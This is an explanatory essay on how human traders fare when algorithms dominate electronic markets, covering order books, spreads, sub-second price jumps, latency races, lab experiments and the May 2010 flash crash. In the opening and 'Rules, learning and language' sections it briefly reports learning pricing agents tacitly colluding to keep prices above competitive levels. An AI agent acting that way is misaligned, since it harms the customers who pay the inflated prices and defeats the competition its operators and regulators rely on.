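# What happens to human participants when AI agents dominate a shared environment

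## Electronic markets as a test case: terms and history

Software agents share a growing number of environments with people. They trade shares, set prices in online shops, bid in auctions, edit encyclopaedia pages and post on social networks. In some of these environments, software takes most of the actions and people have become a minority of the active participants. Financial markets went through this change early, and it is unusually well documented there because exchanges time-stamp every order and economists have had decades to study the results.

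The change raises three questions for the people who remain. The first is how the agents treat them, that is, whether people get the same prices and service as other software, or better, or worse. The second is how well the agents predict them. An agent may exploit a person by predicting them correctly and profiting from it, or it may be systematically wrong about people. Only the systematic error is misprediction, and correcting it may not prevent exploitation. The third is whether people keep a place in the market at all. People can be marginalised, losing presence or influence, without losing money. For example, a floor trader whose job disappears and who then invests cheaply through an index fund has lost a role in the market but may be better off financially.

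Researchers have asked these questions about mixed populations of people and machines well beyond finance. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, argue that such populations can behave in ways nobody could deduce from their members alone. Machines act differently from people, people act differently towards machines, and people may change their behaviour if they only suspect that a machine is present. In markets, their review found better liquidity and pricing, but also price spikes, crashes and reduced human activity. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, consider future populations of many capable agents, some acting as people's assistants or representatives. They sort the possible failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together), conflict (agents with different goals fail to work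 together) and collusion (agents cooperate where they ought to compete), and suggest that the regulation of financial markets holds lessons. They focus on risks and acknowledge leaving out almost all of the potential benefits, many of which appear in the market record.

### How an order book works

Most modern exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose the book for one company's shares looks like this, with prices in dollars:

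| Side | Price | Shares on offer or wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 100.08 | 700 |
| Sell | 100.03 | 500 |
| Sell | 100.01 | 300 |
| Buy | 99.99 | 400 |
| Buy | 99.97 | 600 |

The highest bid from a buyer is 99.99, and the lowest asking price from a seller is 100.01. The two-cent gap between them is the spread. Its midpoint, 100.00, is a rough estimate of what the share is worth at that moment. Someone who wants 100 shares immediately pays 100.01 per share, a cent above the midpoint, and someone who sells immediately receives 99.99, a cent below it.

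Now a buyer sends an immediate order for 1,000 shares, but only 300 are on offer at the best price. The exchange fills 300 at 100.01, the next 500 at 100.03 and the last 200 at 100.08. The buyer pays $100,034, or 3.4 cents a share above the midpoint. The lowest remaining offer is now 100.08, so the spread has widened from two cents to nine for everyone in the market, though nobody has learned anything new about the company. If the buyer had wanted 2,000 shares at up to 100.08, there would not have been enough for sale. *For Better or For Worse* (Asparouhova, Cai and colleagues, 2022) describes rules under which the exchange then fills what it can and adds the remainder to the book as a new standing offer to buy.

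Liquidity is how much a person can trade at once without moving the price far. The book above is liquid for a 100-share order but rather illiquid for a 1,000-share order.

Much of the liquidity comes from market makers, traders who stand ready both to buy and to sell and who earn the spread between the two prices. A market maker who buys at 99.99 and sells at 100.01 makes two cents a share, or one cent per trade measured against the midpoint. The main danger is adverse selection, the loss from trading with someone who knows more or learns it sooner. Suppose good news is about to lift the share to 100.10. If a trader who hears it first buys at 100.01, the market maker has sold for nine cents less than the share is worth and needs nine ordinary trades of the same size to recover the loss.

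A little algebra shows who ends up paying. Let *s* be half the spread in cents, and let *p* be the fraction of trades that come from people who know of a coming ten-cent move. The market maker earns *s* on every other trade and loses 10 − *s* on each informed one, and so breaks even when

(1 − *p*)*s* = *p*(10 − *s*), which gives *s* = 10*p*.

If one trader in ten is informed, half the spread must be one cent, as in the book above. If one in five is informed, it must be two cents, so the spread doubles. The market maker passes this cost on to everyone who trades without special knowledge, including most retail traders (individuals trading on their own account). Speed can therefore narrow or widen the spread. A market maker who withdraws stale offers quickly loses less and can offer a narrower spread. A fast trader who accepts those offers before the market maker can withdraw them widens the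 spread.

### From trading floors to electronic books

For most of the history of exchanges, people traded on them in person. Futures traders stood in pits and agreed prices by shouting and hand signals, and on stock exchange floors brokers carried orders to dealers who specialised in particular shares. In the last decades of the twentieth century, exchanges began moving their order books onto computers, at first alongside the floor and later largely in place of it. This made it possible for other computers to send orders to the exchange.

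Competition between exchanges helped the software spread. In Europe, trading in the same share scattered across several venues after a 2007 law, the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID). *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014), a study for the EU's securities regulator, suggests that this scattering may have encouraged algorithmic trading, and that fast algorithms in turn made the scattering workable by linking the venues.

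In 2013 the CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments*, from the federal agency that regulates futures, described a "fundamental transition from human-centered trading venues" that had already taken place. The automated venues that replaced them ran orders of magnitude faster than any human equivalent. After the pandemic closed the New York Stock Exchange's floor on 23 March 2020, SIFMA (2020), the US securities industry's association, examined whether the exchange was losing market share. In November 2026, Basar (2026) reported in *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* that the exchange had processed more than a trillion messages in a day for the third time in its history, which is more than eleven million a second even when averaged over 24 hours.

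The most detailed dated figures come from US futures. Haynes and Roberts (2019), in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, two economists at the CFTC, classified the volume traded in each group of products by how the orders arrived:

| Futures on | Automated, Nov 2014–Oct 2016 | Automated, Nov 2016–Oct 2018 | Manual but electronic, Nov 2016–Oct 2018 | Pits and privately arranged block trades, Nov 2016–Oct 2018 |
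|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% | 14.4% | 1.2% |
| Share indices | 71.6% | 73.7% | 25.1% | 1.2% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% | 25.3% | 3.5% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% | 29.4% | 3.0% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% | 26.7% | 6.8% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% | 41.3% | 3.2% |

Automation varied widely around the averages. In dairy futures, the automated share was still only 22.9% in the later period. In one heavily traded contract on the Nasdaq 100 stock index, automation declined while total volume grew from 134 million to 176 million contracts.

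The change came later to ordinary share trading in India. According to an editorial in Business Standard, algorithms accounted for about 54% of share trading by value on the country's National Stock Exchange (NSE) by the end of February 2025. People had done most of this trading until 2023–24.

### Why the figures disagree

Estimates of the algorithmic share of trading depend heavily on how trades are counted. Asparouhova and colleagues quote The Economist's estimate that algorithms carried out 90% of trades in equity futures by the end of 2019, well above the 73.7% in the table. Growth over a year or so may explain part of the gap, but the counting method could explain much of it. Every trade has two sides, and a program can be on either or both. If programs account for three quarters of all buying and selling, and orders meet at random, then about 56% of trades have a program on both sides,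 38% match a program with a person, and 6% match two people. The machine share of that market is 56% if only trades between two programs count, 75% if each side is counted separately, and 94% if any trade involving a program counts.

High-frequency traders (HFTs), the algorithmic traders that compete on speeds far below human reaction time and hold positions briefly, are harder still to count. US law had no precise definition of the term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). Bouveret and colleagues measured HFT activity in the same 100 European shares in May 2013 in two ways. When they counted only firms whose main business was high-frequency trading, HFTs accounted for 24% of the value traded, 30% of trades and 58% of orders. When they counted any firm that changed or cancelled its orders in a share very quickly, the figures were 43%, 49% and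 76%. Bouveret and colleagues treat the two results as a lower and an upper bound, because the narrow count leaves out the fast trading desks of investment banks and the broad one includes slower business that the same banks do for clients.

Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic if a computer automatically sets any of an order's main features, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. A pension fund manager who decides to buy a million shares and has a program place the order in pieces over the day therefore counts as an algorithmic trader. Under NSE's published definition, trading is algorithmic if software generates orders when certain conditions are met, without anyone entering them by hand.

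How people trade is also a separate measure from who trades. *Market Pulse*, NSE's monthly review (Patnaik, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026), reports that individuals accounted for 33.1% of share turnover between April and June 2026, almost as much as firms trading their own money (33.9%). Few of those individuals appear to trade through software, since Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump in share* put retail use of algorithms in single digits. Individuals can evidently keep about a third of turnover in a market where programs do more than half of the trading.

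### What domination by agents means

Agents dominate an environment when they take most of the actions and set the pace and terms on which others act. "Agents" here includes both more capable AI and algorithmic traders, which are programs that decide on and send orders without a person approving each one. Agents can dominate even if neither they nor their owners hold most of the wealth.

Four measures help judge a particular case: the agents' share of actions, their speed, their power to set prices, and their share of profits. The first three correspond to parts of the definition. Share of profits does not, but it matters a great deal to the people trading against the agents.

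The four measures can favor different participants, as an invented day's trading shows. A market-making program sends 98% of all the messages in one share, reacts in microseconds, trades a million shares and earns a cent on each, or $10,000. A fund manager has spent weeks reading the company's accounts and believes the share is worth $110. She buys 500,000 shares through a few dozen orders, which lifts the price from $100 to $104, and pays $102 on average. If the price later reaches $110, she has made $4 million. The program then leads on actions and speed, while the manager takes nearly all the profit. They share power over prices, since the program posted the quotes from moment to moment and her judgement moved their level. If she turns out to be wrong about the company, the program leads on profit instead, but the other three measures don't change.

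Wikipedia is a real case of the same kind. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that its bots are far fewer than its human editors but make a disproportionately large share of the edits. Yet the bots need approval and registration, and most run on simple rules. Editors who object to a bot's policing mainly dispute the norm it enforces, apparently regarding the bot as an extension of its owner. The bots do much of the work, but they don't dominate Wikipedia because people set the terms. Programs come much closer to dominating currency futures, where they account for more than four fifths of trading. High-frequency algorithms, which Tsvetkova and colleagues say generally act as market makers, post many of the prices that everyone else must accept or refuse.

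### Three positions for a person

A human participant can act directly, like a retail trader who taps "buy" on a phone; through an agent, like a pension saver whose fund uses software to carry out its trades; or as a supervisor, like a risk officer who watches a firm's programs and can switch them off. The same market can serve these people very differently. Direct traders depend on the prices that faster counterparties offer them, the saver depends largely on whether the fund's software can compete with everyone else's, and the risk officer needs enough time to notice a fault and step in.

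One person can hold more than one position, and can be represented by an agent without being able to supervise it. In laboratory markets that Asparouhova and colleagues ran, participants could trade by hand, deploy a simple trading robot, or do both at once. The average participant deployed a robot in 82% of the rounds in which one was available, yet manual trading made up between 17.4% and 60.2% of volume. Participants chose whether the robot would post prices or accept other people's, and how wide a spread it would use, but they could not stop it once it was running.

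### Rules, learning and language

Most trading algorithms follow fixed or statistically tuned rules. A simple algorithm might offer to buy at a cent below the midpoint and sell at a cent above it, and stop buying once it holds 5,000 shares. Such a program can do harm, as the flash crash of May 2010 suggested, but its owner can read the rules and see what it will do in a given situation.

A learning agent adjusts its behaviour according to its results and may end up acting in ways that nobody programmed. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite simulations in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Agents built on language models can also take a goal stated in ordinary words, read news and documents, plan a series of steps and use other software to carry them out. For comparison with markets, an AI agent is software of either kind that pursues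 a goal over many steps by learning or reasoning.

The long market record is mostly about rule-following programs. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported in November 2026 that nearly half of the firms surveyed had generative AI in production. But human traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected to stay in work for a while yet because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships.

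## Speed beyond human reaction

Speed excludes people from an event that ends before anyone could notice it and act. Merely being slower than a rival is different. An investor who reads a company's results ten seconds after another investor may get a worse price but can still trade on the news, and a faster connection or more practice would help. Nobody can practise enough to react to an event that lasts a fortieth of a second. People can take part in it only through orders or programs already in place.

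A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, according to *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012). In many other activities, the fastest anyone can notice a signal and physically respond is about a second. This limit applies to supervisors as well as traders. *Brave new world*, Johnson and Zhao's review for the UK government's Foresight programme, points out that an attentive person can in principle hit a stop button or cut the power during an event that lasts a few seconds, but not during one that lasts half a second. The flash crash of May 2010 lasted minutes, so people could still take part in it.

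People can gain or lose money in a price dip that ends before they see it. Someone with a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, may sell at the bottom of the dip. Someone else with a standing offer to buy well below the market price may get a bargain in the same dip.

### Price jumps that last less than a second

Johnson and colleagues searched for such events in millisecond price records from many exchanges between 2006 and 2011. They counted a jump if a share's price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 jumps, or roughly 14 per trading day across all the shares in the data. On 4 November 2009, for example, one share fell 14% in 25 milliseconds through 20 successive drops. On 1 October 2010, another rose 26%, also in 25 milliseconds.

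Short jumps were much more common than long ones, with about ten times as many lasting between 100 and 200 milliseconds as between 900 and 1,000. The distribution of jump sizes also changed at around the limit of human reaction speed. Large price changes over minutes, days or months tend to follow a power law, which means that each doubling in size makes a change rarer by about the same factor. Jumps lasting more than a second fitted this pattern well, but shorter ones did not. The change set in at about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 for rises. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people respond faster to falls because most traders own shares and see a fall as a danger.

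They concluded that the market switches at this point from a mixed phase, in which people and machines both move prices, to an all-machine phase. The study appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2013 and strongly influenced public debate about high-frequency trading. However, part of the statistical contrast may come from sample size, because jumps lasting over a second were much rarer and a small sample is harder to distinguish from a power law.

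### A model of crowded strategies

To explain the change, Johnson and colleagues used a model descended from the El Farol problem, in which people decide each night whether to visit a bar that is only enjoyable when it isn't crowded. In the market version, agents repeatedly choose whether to buy or sell, and those in the minority profit. In Johnson and Zhao's example, an agent with $100 orders a share advertised at $10. Most others are selling, so the price drops to $9 before the order goes through. The agent then sells while most others are buying. Their buying lifts the price back to $10, so the agent ends with $101. An agent that goes along with the majority both times buys at $11, sells at $10 and ends with $99.

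Each agent's only input is whether each of the last *m* price moves was up or down. A strategy is a table that gives an action for every possible history. With *m* = 2 there are four histories (down-down, down-up, up-down and up-up), and one strategy might be to buy after down-up and sell after the other three. Each agent has a few strategies, tracks how well each would have done recently, and follows the best. If none has done well enough, the agent does not trade.

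With *m* = 2 there are 16 possible tables, but many are near copies of each other and only eight differ substantially. In general the number of substantially different strategies is *D* = 2ᵐ⁺¹. The crowding ratio compares this with the number of agents:

*η* = 2ᵐ⁺¹/*N* = *D*/*N*.

When *η* is below 1, there are more agents than strategies and some must share. When it is well above 1, most agents have a strategy to themselves. If nearly all agents trade at every step and each holds two strategies, the typical size of a price fluctuation, *σ* (its standard deviation), is at least

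*N* × √[(1 − 1/*D*²)/(3*D*)] when *η* < 1,

and at most √2 times that. In the uncrowded case it is approximately

√[*N*(1 − *N*/*D*)] when *η* > 1.

With 1,001 agents, a short memory and a long one give very different markets:

| | *m* = 3 | *m* = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantially different strategies, *D* | 16 | 16,384 |
| Crowding ratio, *η* | 0.016 | 16.4 |
| Agents per strategy | about 63 | about 0.06 |
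| Typical fluctuation, *σ* | 144 to 204 | about 31 |

The figure of 31 is almost exactly what 1,001 people would produce by tossing coins to decide whether to buy or sell, because their choices would mostly cancel out. Crowding prevents this. If 63 agents decide independently, the numbers of buyers and sellers typically differ by about eight, but if all 63 follow the same table, the difference is 63. Every strategy also has an exact opposite, and agents following it would balance the crowd. But when a strategy scores high, its opposite scores low, so agents with a choice avoid the opposite.

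Crowding can also produce a run of falls. Suppose the most popular strategies sell after three falls in a row. The selling causes a fourth fall, so the last three moves are still all falls, and the same strategies sell again. The run continues until the scores change enough to break it. In the model, greater variety makes the jumps smaller. Adding agents with random strategies shrinks them by a factor of up to √2, and adding agents who do the opposite of the popular strategies shrinks them about tenfold.

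These formulas don't distinguish people from machines, so Johnson and colleagues argued separately that a program acting within milliseconds must be simple and use little memory, which makes *m* small. People, they reasoned, add variety through free will and by overriding their programs. Johnson and Zhao add that trading firms may adopt the same algorithms without knowing it, because their staff share training, magazines and conferences (AI agents raise a similar worry about monoculture). This reasoning is plausible, but nobody measured *m*, *N* or the number of strategies in the real market. The price records also didn't identify who traded, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that choosing between explanations might require such data.

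### Large orders and market rules

Golub, Keane and Poon offered a rival explanation the same year in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). They examined 5,140 jumps that met the same criteria in four volatile months, September to November 2008 and May 2010, and traced most of them to a US market rule and an order type that goes with it.

The rule stops a trader from ignoring a better price on another exchange, but it protects only the best price on each exchange. Suppose exchanges A and B both offer 100 shares at $100.01. The next offers on A are scattered up to $101, while B has another 5,000 shares at $100.02. A buyer can send A an intermarket sweep order, which allows A to fill the order without checking prices elsewhere, as long as the buyer also sends B an order for the 100 shares at its best price. The sweep then buys A's offers up to $101, raising the price there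 by 1% in an instant, while 5,000 cheaper shares are still on offer at B.

Golub and colleagues attributed 67.9% of the jumps to sweep orders. They attributed another 4.6% to a similar process in which an exchange passes on just enough of a large order to match the best prices elsewhere and fills the rest itself. They could not classify the remaining 27.5%. An extreme case came in March 2012, when the exchange operator BATS listed its own shares. A series of sweep orders on Nasdaq took the price from $15.25 to $0.0002 within 1.5 seconds, and BATS withdrew the shares later that day.

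Johnson and colleagues had doubted that market rules caused the jumps, because rises and falls were about equally common, whereas a faulty rule about crashes should affect only falls. That argument doesn't apply to this rule, which treats buying and selling alike. Golub and colleagues still thought high-frequency traders were the likely senders of the sweep orders, because the jumps were so fast, but they offered this as speculation. Only broker-dealers and traders with special access through them can send these orders, and a broker-dealer may be trading for a client.

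Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, tested the two accounts on 5,529 jumps in large US shares during 2007 and 2008. Many programs reacting to each other should move the best quoted price in many small steps, whereas one large order should move it mostly in a single leap. In 57% of falls and 60% of rises, a single order moved the best price by at least 0.5%. In 40% of falls and 45% of rises, one order alone met the 0.8% threshold. A person could have sent such an order. Shares with thinly filled order books were also more vulnerable. Goldman Sachs, whose book had many empty price levels, had 124 jumps in 2008, while Apple, whose book was densely filled, had nine.

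These results weaken the case for an all-machine phase, but they don't show that people caused the jumps. Algorithms can also send large orders, and Braun and colleagues, whose timestamps were accurate only to one second, asked for the work to be repeated with millisecond data. Jumps too fast for people to react to are well established, but their cause is not. For exclusion by speed, the duration matters more than the cause, because even if a person's order sets off a jump, other people still have no time to respond.

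The after-effects last long enough for people to encounter them. Golub and colleagues found that the average spread between the best bid and ask prices across the market rose from 0.24% to 0.58% in the minute after a jump. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of jumps had almost fully reversed after a single trade, but about 30% recovered less than a fifth of the way. Someone who checks the market after a jump with so little recovery may find a different price and a wider spread, with no news to explain either.

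### Races for stale prices

Mini flash crashes are rare in any one share. Latency races, contests to trade at a price that has just gone out of date, are much more common and also too fast for humans to react to.

For example, a market maker might be offering a share at 100.01 when index futures suddenly rise in Chicago. The share is now worth about 100.05, so the market maker sends a message to cancel the offer. At almost the same moment, several fast traders send orders to buy at 100.01. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so one comes first even if everybody learned the news at the same instant. If the cancellation comes first, nobody trades. If a buy order comes first, that buyer gains about four cents a share at the market maker's expense, and the others receive notices that their orders failed.

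This is adverse selection even though everyone in the race has the same public information. A race that the market maker loses counts as an informed trade in the earlier break-even calculation, so races widen the spread that everyone pays.

Ordinary order-book records leave out failed messages, so researchers could see who won a race but not who lost. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used about 2.2 billion messages, including the failures, that the UK regulator had obtained from the London Stock Exchange. The data covered the 350 largest British shares over 43 trading days in August to October 2015. The paper counted an event as a race if at least two participants went after the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The second participant also had to act too soon to be responding to the first,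 and at most 500 microseconds (millionths of a second) later.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Winners most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The median margin was 46 microseconds, about 14,000 times shorter than the grandmaster's 650 milliseconds. In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races in an average FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day, yet races accounted for about 22% of the value traded in the index.

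Six firms won 82% of the races and also accounted for most of the losses, since the same few firms kept racing each other. An order to buy or sell won about 90% of races, and a cancellation won about 10%. The top six firms did about 80% of the taking in races but supplied only 42% of the orders that racers took, so much of the money went from slower participants to the fastest. Many of those slower participants were presumably running algorithms too. A firm in seventh place could buy better equipment, but a person typing in orders has no chance of winning a race.

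The average race was worth about £2. Spread over all trading outside the races, the cost came to about 0.53 basis points, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues judged that ordinary households needn't worry about this when planning their savings. The cost matters more to large investors, and indirectly to pension savers through their funds. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that removing the races, for instance by processing orders in frequent batches, would cut investors' cost of liquidity by 17%.

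Aquilina and colleagues put the total prize at about £60 million a year in British shares and around $5 billion in shares worldwide. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks in one market and ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how a race is defined. They also say that the shift from human to electronic trading has, on the whole, made trading cheaper, although the races offset part of that saving.

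### When haste costs money

Speed wins a latency race because the right action is obvious and only the first to take it profits, but in bargaining over a price, waiting may bring a better offer. Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2023), in *Speed traps*, ran laboratory markets in Wuhan with 746 students and simple trading programs. Each buyer had a private value for each unit and each seller a private cost, and traders earned the difference between that amount and the agreed price. The programs started with a target profit margin and adjusted it in response to market activity. Fast programs could act about once a second and slow ones about once every five seconds. People could react quickly enough to compete with even the fast programs, so the experiment tests the effects of haste rather than of humans being shut out by faster machines.

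In markets with equal numbers of people and programs on each side, fast programs did better than people as buyers but worse as sellers. Slow programs did worse than people as buyers, and about the same as sellers. The differences grew much larger when programs occupied one side of the market and people the other. The table gives the share of all possible gains that sellers captured when they faced six human buyers:

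| Number of sellers | Human sellers | Slow programs | Fast programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 48.7% | 43.5% | 14.3% |
| Two | 61.2% | 62.3% | 25.0% |
| One | 76.2% | 86.0% | 33.3% |

When a fast program was the only seller, it gave up two thirds of the gains from trade, even though having no competitors should have put it in a strong position. The fast programs kept lowering their prices before the human buyers had any reason to accept. The same thing happened in reverse when six fast programs bought from one human seller. The programs kept 2% of the gains, compared with 18% for human buyers. Almost all the possible trades still took place, so the programs' haste mainly moved money from them to the people.

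Slow programs clearly beat fast ones in these one-sided markets, but the evidence that they beat people is weaker. The gap between 86.0% and 76.2% could be chance. Slow buyers started out ahead of human buyers when facing two human sellers, but the sellers learned and the advantage faded by the end of the session. The programs also differed in more than speed. The fast ones adjusted their margins after rejected offers, which the slow ones ignored, and this may partly explain why the fast ones conceded so readily.

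Earlier experiments had found that fast programs beat people fairly consistently. Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems* (2011) traced that advantage mainly to speed and partly to an artificial set-up in which every trader received all their orders at once. When the orders arrived gradually, the programs were less clearly superior.

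## Liquidity in ordinary trading and in flash crashes

A market can be cheap to trade in nearly all the time and still have almost no buyers for a few minutes on a bad day. Average figures barely reflect those minutes. Suppose a share's spread is two cents all year except for 15 minutes, when it widens to $10. The yearly average is still less than 2.2 cents. An occasional trader gains a little from the narrow spread, but can lose far more than it has ever saved them if their shares happen to sell during those 15 minutes.

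### The cost of trading on an ordinary day

Spreads on the New York Stock Exchange fell in the early 2000s while algorithmic trading grew, but firms may simply have used more algorithms in shares that were already becoming cheaper to trade. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008), a working paper published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2011, used a change in how the exchange published its prices to test whether algorithms caused spreads to narrow.

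Until 2003, clerks on the exchange floor typed in the best bid and ask for each share and could barely keep up. The exchange then introduced software that published a new quote whenever the order book changed, so algorithms elsewhere could see current prices immediately. It switched six large companies to the software on 29 January 2003, more than 200 others over the next two months, and the rest on 27 May. On any day in between, Hendershott and colleagues could compare shares that had switched with shares that hadn't. A general rise or fall in the market would affect both groups, so it would not be mistaken for an effect of the software. Their sample covered 1,082 shares over eight months.

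The researchers couldn't tell which orders came from algorithms, so they used the number of electronic messages relative to the value traded as a proxy for algorithmic trading. Message traffic for the largest fifth of companies rose by about 50% as the software was introduced, far more than people typing orders were likely to have added.

For these companies, half the quoted spread narrowed by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Half the effective spread, which uses the prices at which people actually traded, narrowed by 0.17 basis points. Half the effective spread averaged 3.67 basis points for large companies between 2001 and 2005, so traders saved roughly 5%, or 17 cents on a $10,000 order. For the next two fifths of companies by size, it narrowed slightly more, by 0.21 and 0.23 basis points. Hendershott and colleagues found no reliable effect for the smallest companies, possibly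 because most of them switched on the same day, which left little to compare.

The best prices also applied to fewer shares than before. Hendershott and colleagues estimated that an increase in algorithmic trading large enough to narrow the quoted spread by 10% would reduce the quantity offered at the best price by about 4%. A trader who wanted the original quantity would save 10% of the spread on 96% of the order. The trader would lose overall only if the spread on the last 4% was more than 240% wider, which the researchers thought extremely unlikely.

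### Who keeps the saving

Hendershott and colleagues had expected algorithms to compete with each other and so reduce what liquidity suppliers earned. Instead, earnings rose. To see how customers could pay less while suppliers earned more, suppose someone buys a share at 100.01, one cent above the midpoint. If the midpoint is 100.006 five minutes later, the supplier has kept 0.4 cents of that and lost 0.6 cents to adverse selection. With *p* as the price paid, *m*₀ as the midpoint at the time and *m*₅ as the midpoint five minutes later, the customer's cost is

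*p* − *m*₀ = (*p* − *m*₅) + (*m*₅ − *m*₀),

where the first bracket is the supplier's revenue and the second is the loss to adverse selection. The table gives the estimated change in each, in basis points, when the value traded per message falls by $100, meaning that algorithms are more active:

| | Largest fifth of companies | Second fifth | Third fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to customers | −0.18 | −0.32 | −0.35 |
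| Revenue of liquidity suppliers | +0.35 | +0.76 | +1.03 |
| Losses to adverse selection | −0.53 | −1.07 | −1.39 |

The −0.35 change could be due to chance, but the other changes are statistically reliable. Liquidity suppliers lost much less to better-informed traders, but passed on only a quarter to a third of what they saved.

Hendershott and colleagues used a small model to explain why. Suppose a share is worth $100, and its value will move twice, each time up or down by five cents. A human market maker finds it too expensive to follow the news between the two moves, so he bids $99.90 and offers $100.10, which are safe prices whatever happens. Then two customers who know the final value arrive. One will pay up to two cents more than the share is worth, and the other will sell for up to two cents less. If both moves were up, the buyer pays $100.10, and if both were down, the seller accepts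 $99.90. But if the moves cancelled out, the share is worth $100 and nobody trades, because both posted prices are ten cents away.

After an upward move, the share cannot end up worth less than $100, so an algorithm that can follow the news for free bids $99.98. This narrows the spread from 20 cents to 12. If the second move is down, the seller accepts, and a trade happens that would not have happened before. However, the algorithm keeps the whole two-cent gain, because it pays the lowest price the seller would take. Competition from a rival algorithm with the same information could push the bid up to $100, which would give the gain to the seller. Hendershott and colleagues suggested that few firms had good algorithms in 2003, because these took time and money to build.

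Trading records from 2010 show more directly how fast traders gain at the expense of slower ones. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses records of every account that traded the E-mini from 3 to 6 May 2010. The E-mini is a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Of the accounts that bought and sold constantly while holding little, the paper classes the 16 most active as high-frequency traders (HFTs) and about 180 others as market makers.

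On the three ordinary days, the HFTs made 34% of purchases from standing offers. When the price was about to rise, their share was 58% for the last 100 contracts at the old price, then 15% for the first 100 at the new price. Slower buyers therefore often paid one price step more, or $12.50 on a contract worth about $50,000. But the HFTs also sold 38% of the first 100 contracts at the new price, so they supplied much of the liquidity that slower buyers used.

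Kirilenko and colleagues couldn't estimate the total cost to slower traders because the CFTC, the futures regulator, closed the data to academics after the team's first results came out. Aquilina and colleagues measured a similar cost in British shares but still judged that electronic trading had made markets cheaper to use overall. The evidence on ordinary days favours algorithms over the manual system they replaced, although people could pay even less if fast traders competed differently.

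### The crash of 6 May 2010

Markets were already volatile, and liquidity was thinning, when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. New York time. The company was hedging against a fall in the shares it held. The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not name the company in their official report. According to CNNMoney (2010), other reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market.

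People decided to sell, but they left the timing to an algorithm. Its target was 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took. This rule makes sense only if high volume means plenty of buyers. If the market trades 20,000 contracts in a minute, the algorithm tries to sell 1,800 in the next. If other traders then pass contracts back and forth among themselves and volume doubles, it tries to sell 3,600, even though no new investor wants to buy. Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprinted the official report's warning that high volume is not necessarily a reliable sign of liquidity, especially in volatile markets.

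| New York time | E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | The selling algorithm starts |
| 2:32:00–2:45:28 | The price falls 5.1%, and the algorithm sells about 35,000 contracts |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | HFTs trade more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but their combined holdings change by only about 200 |
| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the depth at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
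| 2:45:33–3:08 | The price rises 6.4%, almost back to where it started |

During the pause, traders could place, change and cancel orders, but the exchange did not fill any. It then reopened trading with an auction, and within seconds the price steadied and buyers returned. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause.

The selling far exceeded what market makers would hold. According to the account records, while the price fell, investors who were building up large short positions or selling down holdings that day sold about 83,600 more contracts than they bought. Investors on the opposite side bought about 49,700 more than they sold, leaving a gap of roughly 34,000. HFTs as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the other market makers never held more than 1,500.

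Other short-term traders filled most of the gap, buying about 31,400 contracts more than they sold. Many were probably arbitrageurs, who bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares or funds at the same time. Their trades shifted selling pressure from futures to the stock market, where some shares and funds kept falling even after the E-mini had begun to recover.

### Why market makers step back

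A market maker that holds thousands of contracts in a falling market risks a large loss for a small gain. The HFTs' largest combined holding, about 4,000 contracts, was worth some $200 million. Selling it one price step above the purchase price would earn them $50,000, while a 5.1% fall in price would cost them more than $10 million.

Firms also spend money to stay ready to trade in quiet markets, because they have to keep capital and systems available. Kirilenko and colleagues draw on a model by Huang and Wang in which market makers respond to this cost by taking on only enough risk to handle normal imbalances between buyers and sellers. When an unusually large sell order arrives, they will buy more only at a much lower price. Prices can therefore crash without any news about the companies.

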